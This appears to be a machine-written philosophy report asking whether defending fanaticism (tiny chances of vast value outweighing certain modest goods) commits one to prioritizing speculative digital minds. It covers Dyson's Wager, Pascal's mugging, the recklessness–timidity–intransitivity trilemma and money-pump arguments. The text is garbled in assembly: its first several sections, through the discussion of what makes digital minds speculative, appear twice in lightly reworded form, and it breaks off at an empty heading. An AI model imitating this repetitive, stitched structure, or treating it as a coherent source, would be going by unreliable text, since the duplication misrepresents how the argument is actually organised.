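# Whether Defending Fanaticism Commits One to Prioritizing Speculative Digital Minds

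## Fanaticism, digital minds and the question of commitment

Fanaticism, in the ethics of risk, is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good can be better than any modest good that is certain. Many people find this absurd at first, but some philosophers defend it because they think the ways of avoiding it are worse. Computers may one day run enormous numbers of minds, and something done today may have a very small chance of affecting how many exist or how well they live. Must a defender of fanaticism put that small chance ahead of the needs of people alive now?

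The best-known example in the defence of fanaticism is Dyson's Wager, from Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). A donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets against malaria and would prevent exactly one death with the money. The second funds research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the very distant future. If the research works, people in that future could run human minds on positronium forever, all living blissful lives. There is a tiny chance that the research would succeed only with this donation and would lead to infinitely many blissful lives.

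The physics goes back to Freeman Dyson, who argued in 1979 that a finite stock of energy could power an endless computation if the computation hibernated between bursts of activity and the universe had a particular structure. Wilkinson concedes that the universe probably lacks that structure, but this hardly matters for the example, since the scheme's probability is still above zero. Wilkinson then lowers the odds of success to 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> and supposes that the malaria money would save a billion people instead of one. The usual theory of how to weigh risks still favours the research, which Wilkinson finds counterintuitive.

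The lives at stake in the wager are all digital, so a reader who accepts the verdict of this standard illustration of fanaticism has already accepted one bet on digital minds. Wilkinson assumes that a properly simulated life has the same moral value as a life of flesh and blood, but notes in a footnote that the example requires only that this be epistemically possible, meaning that nothing we know rules it out. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that simulated lives matter as ours do still faces the wager, because the chance of a good result is a million times smaller but still above zero.

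All the same, an example with stipulated odds and an infinite prize cannot show what fanaticism recommends to an actual donor.

### Prospects, value and fanaticism

A prospect, or lottery, is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A raffle ticket with a 1% chance of $500 and a 99% chance of nothing is a prospect, and so is each donation in Dyson's Wager.

Expected value theory ranks prospects by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the example of two charities, one certain to save one person and the other with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity will probably save nobody, but its expected value is ten lives, so the theory ranks it higher.

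Applying expected value theory requires knowing how good the outcomes are. According to totalism, an outcome is better the greater the total value of the lives in it, with no upper limit. A thousand extra happy lives therefore improve a world of many trillions of people by as much as a thousand equally happy lives improve a small one. Together, totalism and expected value theory directly imply the verdict in Dyson's Wager. Wilkinson notes that many rival theories of value imply similar verdicts in suitably altered cases.

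Fanaticism itself is a more modest claim than expected value theory. In Wilkinson's formulation, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that the risky lottery below is better than the safe one:

- L<sub>risky</sub>: value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise
- L<sub>safe</sub>: value v for certain

Let v be 100 lives saved and ε one in a trillion. Under expected value theory, a chance ε of V is better than a certain v only if V exceeds 100 trillion lives. Fanaticism requires only that some V be large enough. A person can accept it without a formula for how large V has to be, which makes it easier to defend but harder to apply.

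The definition covers only finite values, but Dyson's Wager offers an infinite one. Wilkinson connects the two with Stochastic Dominance, a principle which implies that a lottery gets better if one of its outcomes improves and the probabilities stay the same. If some finite number of blissful lives at probability ε is better than saving one person, then infinitely many at the same probability must be better too.

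Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same view "recklessness" and argue that anyone who rejects it must accept either timidity about small risks or intransitive rankings. They observe that under expected value theory, recklessness holds exactly when the value of payoffs has no upper bound. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds two ideas in fanaticism, that some things are extremely valuable and that an absurdly small chance of such a thing can be worth a large sacrifice. One could deny either idea, though Russell warns that they are not always easy to separate.

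Negative fanaticism, the counterpart for harms, holds that a tiny chance of a large enough harm is worse than the certainty of any finite harm. On this view, it would be better to let a thousand people die than to run a one-in-a-trillion risk of tormenting some large enough number of people. Russell thinks it natural, though not logically required, for the positive and negative views to go together. Both matter here because digital minds might suffer as well as flourish.

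Pascal's mugging is the usual example for making this reasoning look ridiculous. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will use them to keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal can then expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet. Bostrom credits the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, so the victims in the original mugging are also simulated minds. (Even with one arrow fewer, the number is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high.)

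In Bostrom's story, the mugger asks for the probability first and names the prize afterwards. Fanaticism follows the same order, since it holds that for any fixed probability, some prize is large enough to justify the gamble. But the mugger can promise as large a prize as he needs, while a charity is limited to the number of minds the future could actually hold. A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, is closer to the charity's position because it replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and very small chances that everyday acts affect it.

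### Digital minds and what makes them speculative

In this report, a digital mind is a mind running on a computer that would have experiences or interests. It could be an AI system or a working simulation of a human brain. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, count any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, brain simulations included. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, instead defines digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they experience anything. A companion program with a steady character and lasting aims could meet Shiller's definition without meeting Caviola and Saad's. Forecasts of "digital minds" may therefore not be forecasts of the same thing, and Shiller's are not counts of beings that matter morally.

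A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, contrast this with a person's wheelchair, which may matter a great deal, but only because of what it does for the person. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, say that if we can benefit or harm something, in the sense of making its life go better or worse, that is enough to make it a moral patient, though there may be other ways of being one.

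People often call concern for digital minds speculative. The word can express doubt about at least three things: the moral status of digital agents, the size of future populations, and the influence of present acts on the far future. Birnbaum (2026) lists these as unknowns when discussing the long-term stakes in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*.

One source of doubt about digital minds is whether they could have moral status. Some theories of consciousness rule digital minds out. Butlin and Lappas report that Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks fine details of nervous systems may matter for consciousness and are hard to reproduce in other materials, and that Anil Seth thinks only living things can be conscious. Other theories allow for digital minds. The 67 respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle,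 though the survey probably over-represents people who already took the subject seriously. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* gives a probability of about 70% that AI moral patients are possible. These figures concern possibility, and the chance that a particular future system is a moral patient could be much lower, but they are far above one in a trillion. Someone with roughly this much doubt about moral status, and no other doubts, would have little need of fanaticism to take digital minds seriously.

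The main reason to expect vast populations of digital minds is that software is easy to copy. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin think the number of conscious systems could explode if there are incentives to build them, but they also consider the possibility that such systems will have little commercial value and remain curiosities. Birnbaum calls the argument for vast numbers underdeveloped. In Shiller's forecasts, which run only to 2050, most of the expected number of digital minds comes from unlikely scenarios in which certain kinds become extremely numerous.

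Even if trillions of digital minds will exist and will matter as much as we do, a donation today might do nothing for them, because institutions, technologies or AI systems that do not yet exist may determine how they live. Research done now may also duplicate what later researchers or machines would have found anyway. Wilkinson avoids this difficulty in Dyson's Wager by stipulating that the discovery will be made if and only if the donation is made. Outside that example, I suspect that uncertainty about our influence is a large part of why the probability of helping is so small. The chance that one donor makes a difference to digital minds may be minute even though the chance that vast numbers of them will exist is fairly high.

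## Fanaticism, digital minds and the question of commitment

Fanaticism, in the ethics of risk, is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good can be better than any modest good that is certain. Many people find this absurd at first, but some philosophers defend it because they think the alternatives are worse. Computers may one day run enormous numbers of minds, and something done today may have a very small chance of affecting how many of those minds exist or how well they live. This raises the question of whether a defender of fanaticism must put that small chance ahead of the needs of people alive now.

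The best-known example in the defence of fanaticism is Dyson's Wager, from Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). A donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets against malaria and would use the money to prevent exactly one death. The second funds research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the very distant future. If the research succeeds, people in that future could use positronium to run human minds living blissful lives, and could do so forever. There is a tiny chance that the research would succeed only with this donation and would lead to infinitely many blissful lives.

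The physics goes back to Freeman Dyson, who argued in 1979 that a finite stock of energy could power an endless computation if the computation hibernated from time to time and the universe had a particular structure. Wilkinson concedes that the universe probably does not have that structure, but this hardly matters for the example, since an unlikely scheme still has a probability above zero. Wilkinson then lowers the odds of success to 1 in 10^100 and supposes that the malaria money would save a billion people instead of one. Expected value theory, the standard way of weighing risks, still favours the research, which conflicts with Wilkinson's own intuition.

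The lives at stake in the wager are all digital, so a reader who accepts the verdict of this standard illustration of fanaticism has already accepted one bet on digital minds. Wilkinson assumes that a properly simulated life has the same moral value as a flesh-and-blood life, but notes in a footnote that the example needs only the epistemic possibility of this, meaning that nothing we know rules it out. If someone gives a one-in-a-million chance to simulated lives mattering as ours do, the wager still applies, because the chance of a good result is a million times smaller but still above zero.

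All the same, an example with stipulated odds and an infinite prize cannot settle what fanaticism recommends to an actual donor.

### Prospects, value and fanaticism

A prospect, or lottery, is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A raffle ticket with a 1% chance of $500 and a 99% chance of nothing is a prospect, and so is each donation in Dyson's Wager.

Expected value theory ranks prospects by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An example in *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one person for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity will probably save nobody, but its expected value is ten lives, so the theory ranks it higher.

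Applying expected value theory requires a way to measure how good outcomes are. According to totalism, an outcome's value is the sum of the value of all the lives in it, with no upper limit. A thousand extra happy lives therefore add as much value to a world of many trillions as to a small one. Together, totalism and expected value theory imply the verdict in Dyson's Wager. Wilkinson notes that many rival theories of value give similar verdicts in suitably altered cases.

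Fanaticism itself is a more modest claim than expected value theory. In Wilkinson's formulation, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that the risky lottery below is better than the safe one:

- Risky: value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise
- Safe: value v for certain

Suppose v is 100 lives saved and ε is one in a trillion. Under expected value theory, a chance ε of saving V lives is better than saving v for certain only if V exceeds 100 trillion. Fanaticism requires only that some V be large enough. This makes it easier to defend but harder to apply, because a person can accept it without a formula for how large V must be.

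The definition covers only finite values, whereas Dyson's Wager involves an infinite one. Wilkinson connects them with the principle of Stochastic Dominance, which implies that improving one of a lottery's possible outcomes without changing the probabilities improves the lottery. If some finite number of blissful lives at probability ε is better than saving one person, then infinitely many at the same probability must be better too.

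Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same view "recklessness" and argue that anyone who rejects it must accept either timidity about small risks or intransitive rankings. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, separates it into the idea that some things are extremely valuable and the idea that an absurdly small chance of getting one can be worth a large sacrifice. One could deny either, though Russell warns that they are not always easy to separate.

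Negative fanaticism, the counterpart for harms, holds that a tiny chance of a large enough harm is worse than any finite harm that is certain. On this view, it would be better to let a thousand people die than to run a one-in-a-trillion risk of tormenting some sufficiently vast number. Russell thinks the positive and negative views naturally go together, though logic doesn't require it. Both matter here because digital minds might suffer as well as flourish.

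Pascal's mugging is the usual way to make this reasoning look ridiculous. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will use them to keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days against the loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Bostrom credits the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. (Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high.) The victims in the original mugging are therefore simulated minds too.

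In Bostrom's story, the mugger asks for the probability first and then names the prize. Fanaticism follows the same order, since it holds that for any probability, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble worth taking. But a charity can't set the prize as high as it needs to, as the mugger can, because it is limited by how many minds the future could actually hold. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue, is closer to the charity's position because it replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and very small chances that everyday acts affect it.

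### Digital minds and what makes them speculative

A digital mind is a mind running on a computer, whether an AI system or a simulated human, that would have experiences or interests. Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) counts any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) instead uses observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether the systems experience anything. A companion program with a steady character and lasting aims could meet Shiller's definition but not Caviola and Saad's. Forecasts of "digital minds" may therefore be forecasts of different things, and Shiller's are not counts of beings that matter morally.

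A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, contrast this with a person's wheelchair, which may matter a great deal, but only because of what it does for the person. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, add that anything with morally significant interests, which we can make better or worse off, is a moral patient, though they leave open that there are other ways of being one.

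People often call concern for digital minds speculative. The word can express at least three doubts, about the moral status of digital agents, the size of future populations, and the influence of present acts on the far future. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (Birnbaum, 2026) lists all three as unknowns when discussing the long-term stakes.

One source of doubt is whether digital minds could have moral status. Some theories of consciousness rule out digital minds. Butlin and Lappas describe the views of Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that fine details of nervous systems may matter for consciousness and are hard to reproduce in other materials, and Anil Seth, who thinks that only living things can be conscious. Other theories allow for digital minds. The 67 respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median probability of 90% that they are possible in principle,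 though the survey probably over-represents people who already took the subject seriously. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* puts the probability that AI moral patients are possible at about 70%. These figures are far above one in a trillion, though they concern only possibility, and the chance that a particular future system is a moral patient could be much lower. Someone whose only doubt was about moral status, and whose doubt was roughly this strong, would have little need of fanaticism to take digital minds seriously.

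The main reason to expect vast populations of digital minds is that software is easy to copy. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin write in *Digital Minds* that the number of conscious systems could explode if there are incentives to build them, but that such systems might instead have little commercial value and remain curiosities. Birnbaum calls the argument for vast numbers underdeveloped. In Shiller's forecasts, which run only to 2050, the expected number of digital minds comes mainly from unlikely scenarios in which certain kinds become extremely numerous.

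Even if trillions of digital minds will exist and will matter as much as we do, a donation today might do nothing for them, because institutions, technologies or AI systems that do not yet exist may settle how they live. Research done now may also duplicate what later researchers or machines would have found anyway. Wilkinson avoids this difficulty in Dyson's Wager by stipulating that the discovery comes with the donation and only with it. For a real donor, doubt about influence may well be much of the reason the probability of helping is so small. The chance that vast numbers of digital minds will exist could be respectable while the chance that one gift makes a difference to them is minute.

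The probability that matters for a decision is the product of all three. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 2 chance that digital minds would be moral patients, a 1 in 100 chance that vast numbers of them exist if they would be, and a 1 in 1 trillion chance that a donation improves their lives if both are true. The donation then has a 1 in 200 trillion chance of doing what the donor hopes.

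### The argument from fanaticism to digital minds

The inference from fanaticism to a priority for digital minds needs five premises:

1. Fanaticism is true.
2. Digital lives add value without limit, and there is some chance of affecting vast numbers of them.
3. The numbers are large enough for that chance, however small it is.
4. No rival use of the same resources is a better prospect.
5. We ought to give priority to the better prospect.

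It follows that we ought to put vast, improbable populations of digital minds ahead of present human needs. A defender of fanaticism has so far accepted only premise 1. She is committed to the conclusion if she cannot reasonably deny the other four premises, or if her reasons for accepting fanaticism also support them.

Premise 2 specifies which good has unlimited value. Beckstead and Thomas define recklessness relative to a type of payoff, so a theory could in principle be reckless about years of human life but limit the value of digital lives. The premise also covers affecting digital minds, not only creating them. If the aim is to prevent their suffering, premise 1 needs negative fanaticism instead of positive fanaticism.

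Premise 3 raises the question of how many minds there could be. Fanaticism implies that some number is large enough for any given probability, but not that the universe could hold that many minds or that the probability stays the same as the number grows.

The argument needs premise 4 because fanaticism is about choosing between a long shot and a sure thing, and donors have more than two options. Russell gives the example of a real choice between preventing thousands of cases of malaria and very slightly reducing the risk of extreme catastrophe from climate change, artificial intelligence or pandemics. Reducing that risk is a long shot that competes with work on digital minds as well as with malaria prevention.

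As for premise 5, Wilkinson introduces Dyson's Wager by asking both what the donor ought to do and which option is better, but defines fanaticism only in terms of what is better. A donor can therefore agree that the positronium research is the better prospect and still buy the bednets without contradicting Wilkinson's definition. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, which also presents the wager, instead defines fanaticism as a claim about which lottery rationality requires us to choose. Beckstead and Thomas are inclined to think that one ought often to choose the best prospect, but decline to commit to this being true in general.

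## The choice between recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

Few people would accept premise 1, fanaticism itself, on first hearing. The usual argument for it is that rejecting it means giving up something else that is hard to give up. Beckstead and Thomas introduce the problem with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one good for ten years that works only with probability 0.999, and the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person predictably dies that night.

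| Trades made | Happy years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 0.905 |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Turning down ten times as many years because of a 0.1% fall in probability seems far too cautious, but swapping a certain year for the last ticket seems mad. Yet if each ticket is better than the one before, the last should be better than the first. No trade stands out as the place to stop. Even the 693rd, which takes the chance of survival below one half, is as good a trade as the 692nd.

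### The trilemma and its proof

The paradox does not depend on these numbers or on years of life. Write (x, p) for the prospect of getting payoff x with probability p and nothing otherwise. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how good prospects are must have at least one of these properties:

- **Timidity:** however strictly we define a "slight" decrease in probability, there are a finite payoff x and positive probabilities p and q, with q slightly below p, such that (x, p) is no worse than (y, q) for every finite payoff y.
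- **Recklessness:** in effect, fanaticism stated for payoffs, so that whatever finite x and positive p we choose, some finite y makes (y, p) better than x for certain.
- **Intransitivity:** for some prospects A, B and C, A is better than B, which is better than C, yet A is not better than C.

A timid theory rejects at least one trade like the devil's, no matter how much he adds to the prize. A reckless theory recommends trading all the way to the last ticket, or to a similar one with a bigger prize. An intransitive theory can approve every trade without ranking the last ticket above the first.

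The proof starts with a theory that is not timid and shows that it must be reckless if it is transitive:

1. Since the theory is not timid, there is some definition of "slight" on which a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in probability.
2. Take any certain payoff x and any target probability, such as one in a trillion. A finite number of slight decreases leads from certainty down to the target.
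3. At each decrease, choose a new payoff large enough to make the new prospect better than the previous one.
4. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than x for certain. Since x and the target could have been anything, the theory is reckless.

Nothing here assumes expected value theory, or even that value comes in measurable amounts.

One possible objection to step 2 is that a series of slight decreases could approach a threshold without ever passing it, as 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 begin a series that halves its distance from 0.5 each time. Binmore and Voorhoeve raised this objection to similar arguments about pain, comparing them to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Carlson answers in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that the steps can all be the same size, which guarantees that the series reaches the other end. The devil similarly uses the same factor, 0.999, every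 time. Beckstead and Thomas answer more generally by assuming that, for any given probability, all probabilities within some interval around it count as close to it. Once the series is inside the interval around 0.5, one slight decrease takes it to 0.5 and another takes it below.

A different kind of threshold rule is to ignore all chances below, say, 1 in 100,000. Someone who follows this rule will refuse the devil's 11,508th trade, however large the prize, because it lowers the chance of winning slightly, to just below the threshold. That refusal is timidity, so this person has not escaped the trilemma. Beckstead and Thomas call an extreme form of timidity "threshold timidity". On that view, the prospect of creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than the prospect of creating one life with a probability just above it.

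### Digital lives and digital suffering

The proof works for any type of payoff that can grow without limit, such as the number of good digital lives. Suppose the first option creates one such life for certain, and each later option creates ten times as many lives as the one before, with 0.999 times the probability. If each option is better than the one before, then by transitivity a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of creating 10^50,000 good digital lives is better than creating one for certain.

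Doubt about whether digital minds matter morally does not break this sequence, because it lowers the probability of a good result by the same proportion for every option. A defender of fanaticism who finds the trades attractive for human lives but not for digital lives needs some other reason for the difference, such as a limit on the value of digital lives.

However, the sequence compares digital lives only with more digital lives. To reach a conclusion about present human needs, it has to start with a number of digital lives that would be better, if certain, than meeting those needs. Someone who thinks that no number of digital lives could outweigh one human life can accept every trade in the sequence and still prioritize the human life.

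The trilemma also leaves open how many digital lives are enough to make up for a tiny probability. At the devil's rate, the hundredth trade already offers 10^100 lives, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, while the probability is still about 90%. Every option with a tiny probability therefore involves a population that looks physically impossible. But a lower rate may be enough. If 0.2% more lives made up for each 0.1% fall in probability, 50,000 trades starting from one life would end at only about 10^43 lives. Premise 3 depends on which rate is right, and a person can reject timidity without knowing that.

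The same argument works for harms and leads to negative fanaticism, the view that for any finite harm x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite harm y such that a chance p of y is worse than x for certain. Suppose one digital mind will certainly suffer a year of agony, and consider a series of alternatives, each with ten times as many minds in agony as the one before but 0.999 times the probability. Each alternative seems worse than the one before. If so, and if "worse than" is transitive, it is better to let the one mind suffer than to accept a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 that 10^50,000 minds will suffer.

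To avoid this conclusion while keeping transitivity, one must accept negative timidity, the view that for some harm, some slight decrease in its probability is worth having even if the harm becomes vastly greater. A 10% risk of agony for some large number of digital minds would then be no better than a 9.99% risk of agony for any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against negative timidity, because it can require taking extreme gambles with terrible outcomes and because they doubt that additional years of bad life become any less bad as they accumulate. If they are right, the trilemma gives more support to a donor who wants to prevent digital suffering than to one who wants to create happy digital lives.

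### Wilkinson's continuum argument

Wilkinson credits a version of the same argument to Beckstead and presents it as the first of several for fanaticism. The first option saves one stranger's life for certain. The next saves 10^10 lives with probability 0.999999, and the one after that saves 10^(10^10) lives with probability 0.999999². After about 28 million steps, the probability is below one in a trillion. If each option is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving the stranger for certain.

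Apart from transitivity, the argument relies on a principle that Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs. This is the claim that there is some number r below 1 such that, for any value v and any probability p, some multiple of v at probability r × p is better than v at probability p. (Wilkinson's printed statement reverses the two lotteries, but the argument needs them in this order.) r can be as close to 1 as one likes, but it must be the same for every v and p so that repeated trades eventually take the probability below any positive level.

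Minimal Trade-Offs is a weak principle, since it requires only that some larger payoff can make up for a fall in probability, without saying how much larger. But Wilkinson admits that some people will find it easier to deny the principle than to accept fanaticism. They can hold that below some level of probability, perhaps an unknown or vague one, no payoff is large enough to make up for a further fall. Wilkinson sees no obvious problem with this view apart from its clash with intuition, and then offers other arguments that don't depend on the principle.

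Someone who accepts fanaticism only because of the continuum argument therefore relies on one intuition to overrule another. There is some reason to trust the intuition in favour of each trade more than the intuition against the last option, because each trade involves a small and easily understood change, while the last option involves a number nobody can picture. But the later trades also involve numbers that are just as hard to picture.

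### What timidity costs

Timidity can sound reasonable when the payoff is already enormous, because even a slightly lower chance of getting it is then a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show that timid theories also have to make much stranger judgements. The raffle gives a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that this is no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number of lives, however large.

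Suppose we change the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% failure rate, and still saves 999 when it fails. Compared with the original, there is a 0.099 chance of saving ten times as many people and a 0.001 chance of saving one fewer. This looks like a great improvement. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a failure to 998, which also looks like a great improvement. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 lives when it works and nobody when it fails. The result is a 0.099 chance of saving a vast number of people, which is exactly what the timid theory did not rank as better.

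If every change was an improvement, the final raffle is better than the original and the timid theory is wrong. A defender of timidity who keeps transitivity must find a change that was not an improvement. For that change, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing one life would matter at least as much as a 99 times greater chance of saving ten times as many people. Larger gains would not help, because the timid theory rejects the final raffle whatever its prize. The defender can no longer appeal to the importance of a slight change in the chance of something enormous, because the possible loss at each step is a single life.

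The defender can reply that timidity requires only some slight decrease in probability that no larger payoff can make up for. A timid theory can place that decrease where the payoffs are far larger than 1,000 lives. Every change to this raffle would then be acceptable, and the theory would go wrong only in a version with astronomical numbers. The objection is the same in principle there, but it has less intuitive force because most people have no firm view about such cases. The theory would also give normal verdicts about ordinary charity, and might be timid only about the populations that make digital minds seem so important.

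Beckstead and Thomas find other problems with timidity, including that a timid ranking can depend on events in remote places and times. They also argue that timidity tends to lead to extreme risk aversion. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life are already worth nearly as much as any number of extra years could be. Now compare two coin tosses, neither of which involves tiny probabilities. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid theory may rank the first toss higher, because increasing the happy years by 70 orders of magnitude adds less value than the extra second of misery takes away.

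### What intransitivity costs

The remaining option is to accept that every trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is therefore better than the first. The best-known case for intransitivity comes from comparisons of pain. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes two questions for audiences. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. The second is whether it would be better to live a very long life with 15 mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture, or an equally long life with 16 bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that over 95% of people choose the shorter, slightly worse pain in the first case and the life without torture in the second, however long the lives are.

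These answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. Starting from the torture, one can repeatedly make the pain slightly milder but much longer, until it amounts to one extra mosquito bite a month. According to the first answer, each change makes things worse, so the torture should be better than the extra bites.

Temkin explains the conflict with what he calls the Essentially Comparative View, on which the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. Duration may matter most when two pains are about equally intense, while intensity may matter most when one is torture and the other an itch. A similar explanation could apply to the devil's tickets. The number of years matters most when two tickets are almost equally likely to work, but the near certainty of dying that night might matter more when we compare the first ticket with the last.

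Wilkinson replies that the most compelling arguments against transitivity assume several kinds of moral value, while totalism recognizes only one. This weakens the analogy with pain but does not clearly settle the matter for prospects, which differ in probability as well as in value. Beckstead and Thomas point to another difference, which makes their own sequence harder to dismiss. A series of pains might conceal an important boundary, such as the one between agony and mere discomfort, whereas probabilities have a well-understood numerical structure and no natural boundary between high and low.

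The evidence that people hold intransitive views is also mixed. Temkin's estimate comes from asking audiences, and it concerns pains within one life. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, discusses a version with a choice between curing one person of a terminal illness and curing many people of lesser harms. The only relevant study Voorhoeve knew of found that just a minority of respondents accepted both judgements that generate the conflict. Voorhoeve also cites research showing that people undervalue saving large numbers from harm, so their intuitions about the far end of such a series may be unreliable. The same doubt applies to the feeling that the devil's last ticket must be worse than a guaranteed year of life.

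The standard objection to intransitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that each seem worth paying for but together leave a person with what they started with and less money. If the dying person prefers each new ticket to the one before but prefers the certain year to the last ticket, the devil can charge a small fee for each of the 50,000 trades and another to swap the last ticket for the original. The dying person will then have paid 50,001 fees for a ticket that God had already given them for free.

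Temkin's defence is that the pump shows only that it would be irrational to have such preferences and also keep acting on them. People want their lives to go well, and someone who sees that the trades lead to ruin can stop. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump but describes another that works on people who look ahead. Here is how it would go with the devil's tickets:

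1. The dying person holds the certain year. The devil asks for a small fee to go away.
2. If the dying person refuses, the devil offers to swap the certain year for the 50,000th ticket. If the dying person refuses that too, he offers the 49,999th, and so on down to the first, which is good for ten years with probability 0.999.
3. The dying person would accept the first ticket if things got that far, because it is better than the certain year.
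4. Turning down the second ticket therefore means ending up with the first, and the second is better. So the dying person would accept the second. The same reasoning applies to the third and all the others, up to the 50,000th.
5. Refusing to pay the fee therefore means ending up with the 50,000th ticket. The dying person prefers the certain year, even minus a small fee, and pays.

The dying person has given something up to keep what was already theirs, even though they knew in advance everything the devil would do. They could avoid this by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan even when offered a better ticket. Gustafsson argues against this, on the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open.

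Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, thinks the trouble goes deeper than losing money. Imagine that someone can choose, at no cost, from the whole series of pains between torture and mosquito bites. If the rankings form a circle, every option is worse than some other, so the person might conclude that any choice is as good as any other and pick the torture. Wanting to avoid going broke would not stop them. Voorhoeve makes a similar point, that someone with circular rankings cannot avoid choosing an option they regard as worse than another. A dying person who could pick any of the devil's tickets would likewise find a better one whichever they picked.

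Stuart Rachels, who devised the first of these arguments from pain, replied to the money pump that a rational person need not always prefer what is better and act on that preference. If he is right, premise 5 is also in doubt, because it moves from which prospect is better to what we ought to put first. Someone who gives up transitivity and accepts this reply could therefore resist the conclusion about digital minds at two points, by rejecting transitivity and by rejecting premise 5, but would then need some other account of how to choose.

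Handfield suggests keeping transitivity and accepting that some neighbouring pains in the series are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A person might be unable to rank many years of flu against even more years of migraine, even with a small bonus added to one of them. This is a plausible way to resist Temkin's argument, but it does not avoid the trilemma. If two of the devil's tickets remain incomparable however large the prize on the less likely one, then the more likely ticket is no worse, which is enough for timidity.

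Temkin used to claim that transitivity fails, but no longer does. He now compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who must drop one but cannot bear to lose any. Kagan, in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), agrees that the judgements in Temkin's examples are incompatible, but says that only one example, which involves infinity, inclines him to deny transitivity.

Beckstead and Thomas endorse none of the three options. They find recklessness and timidity implausible for many types of goods, and recklessness also conflicts with some attractive dominance principles. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it would be fair to become more confident that it fails, since their paper raises new problems only for the other two views. Their trilemma therefore commits someone to fanaticism only if they also judge it the least bad of the three options. Wilkinson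 makes that judgement, but Beckstead and Thomas do not.

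## Further arguments for fanaticism and the objections to them

A person can avoid fanaticism and still resolve the trilemma by accepting timidity. Wilkinson further argues that this position is harder to defend than it seems, because it conflicts with principles that look harmless. Critics mainly reply that fanatics must violate closely related principles.

### Scale Independence

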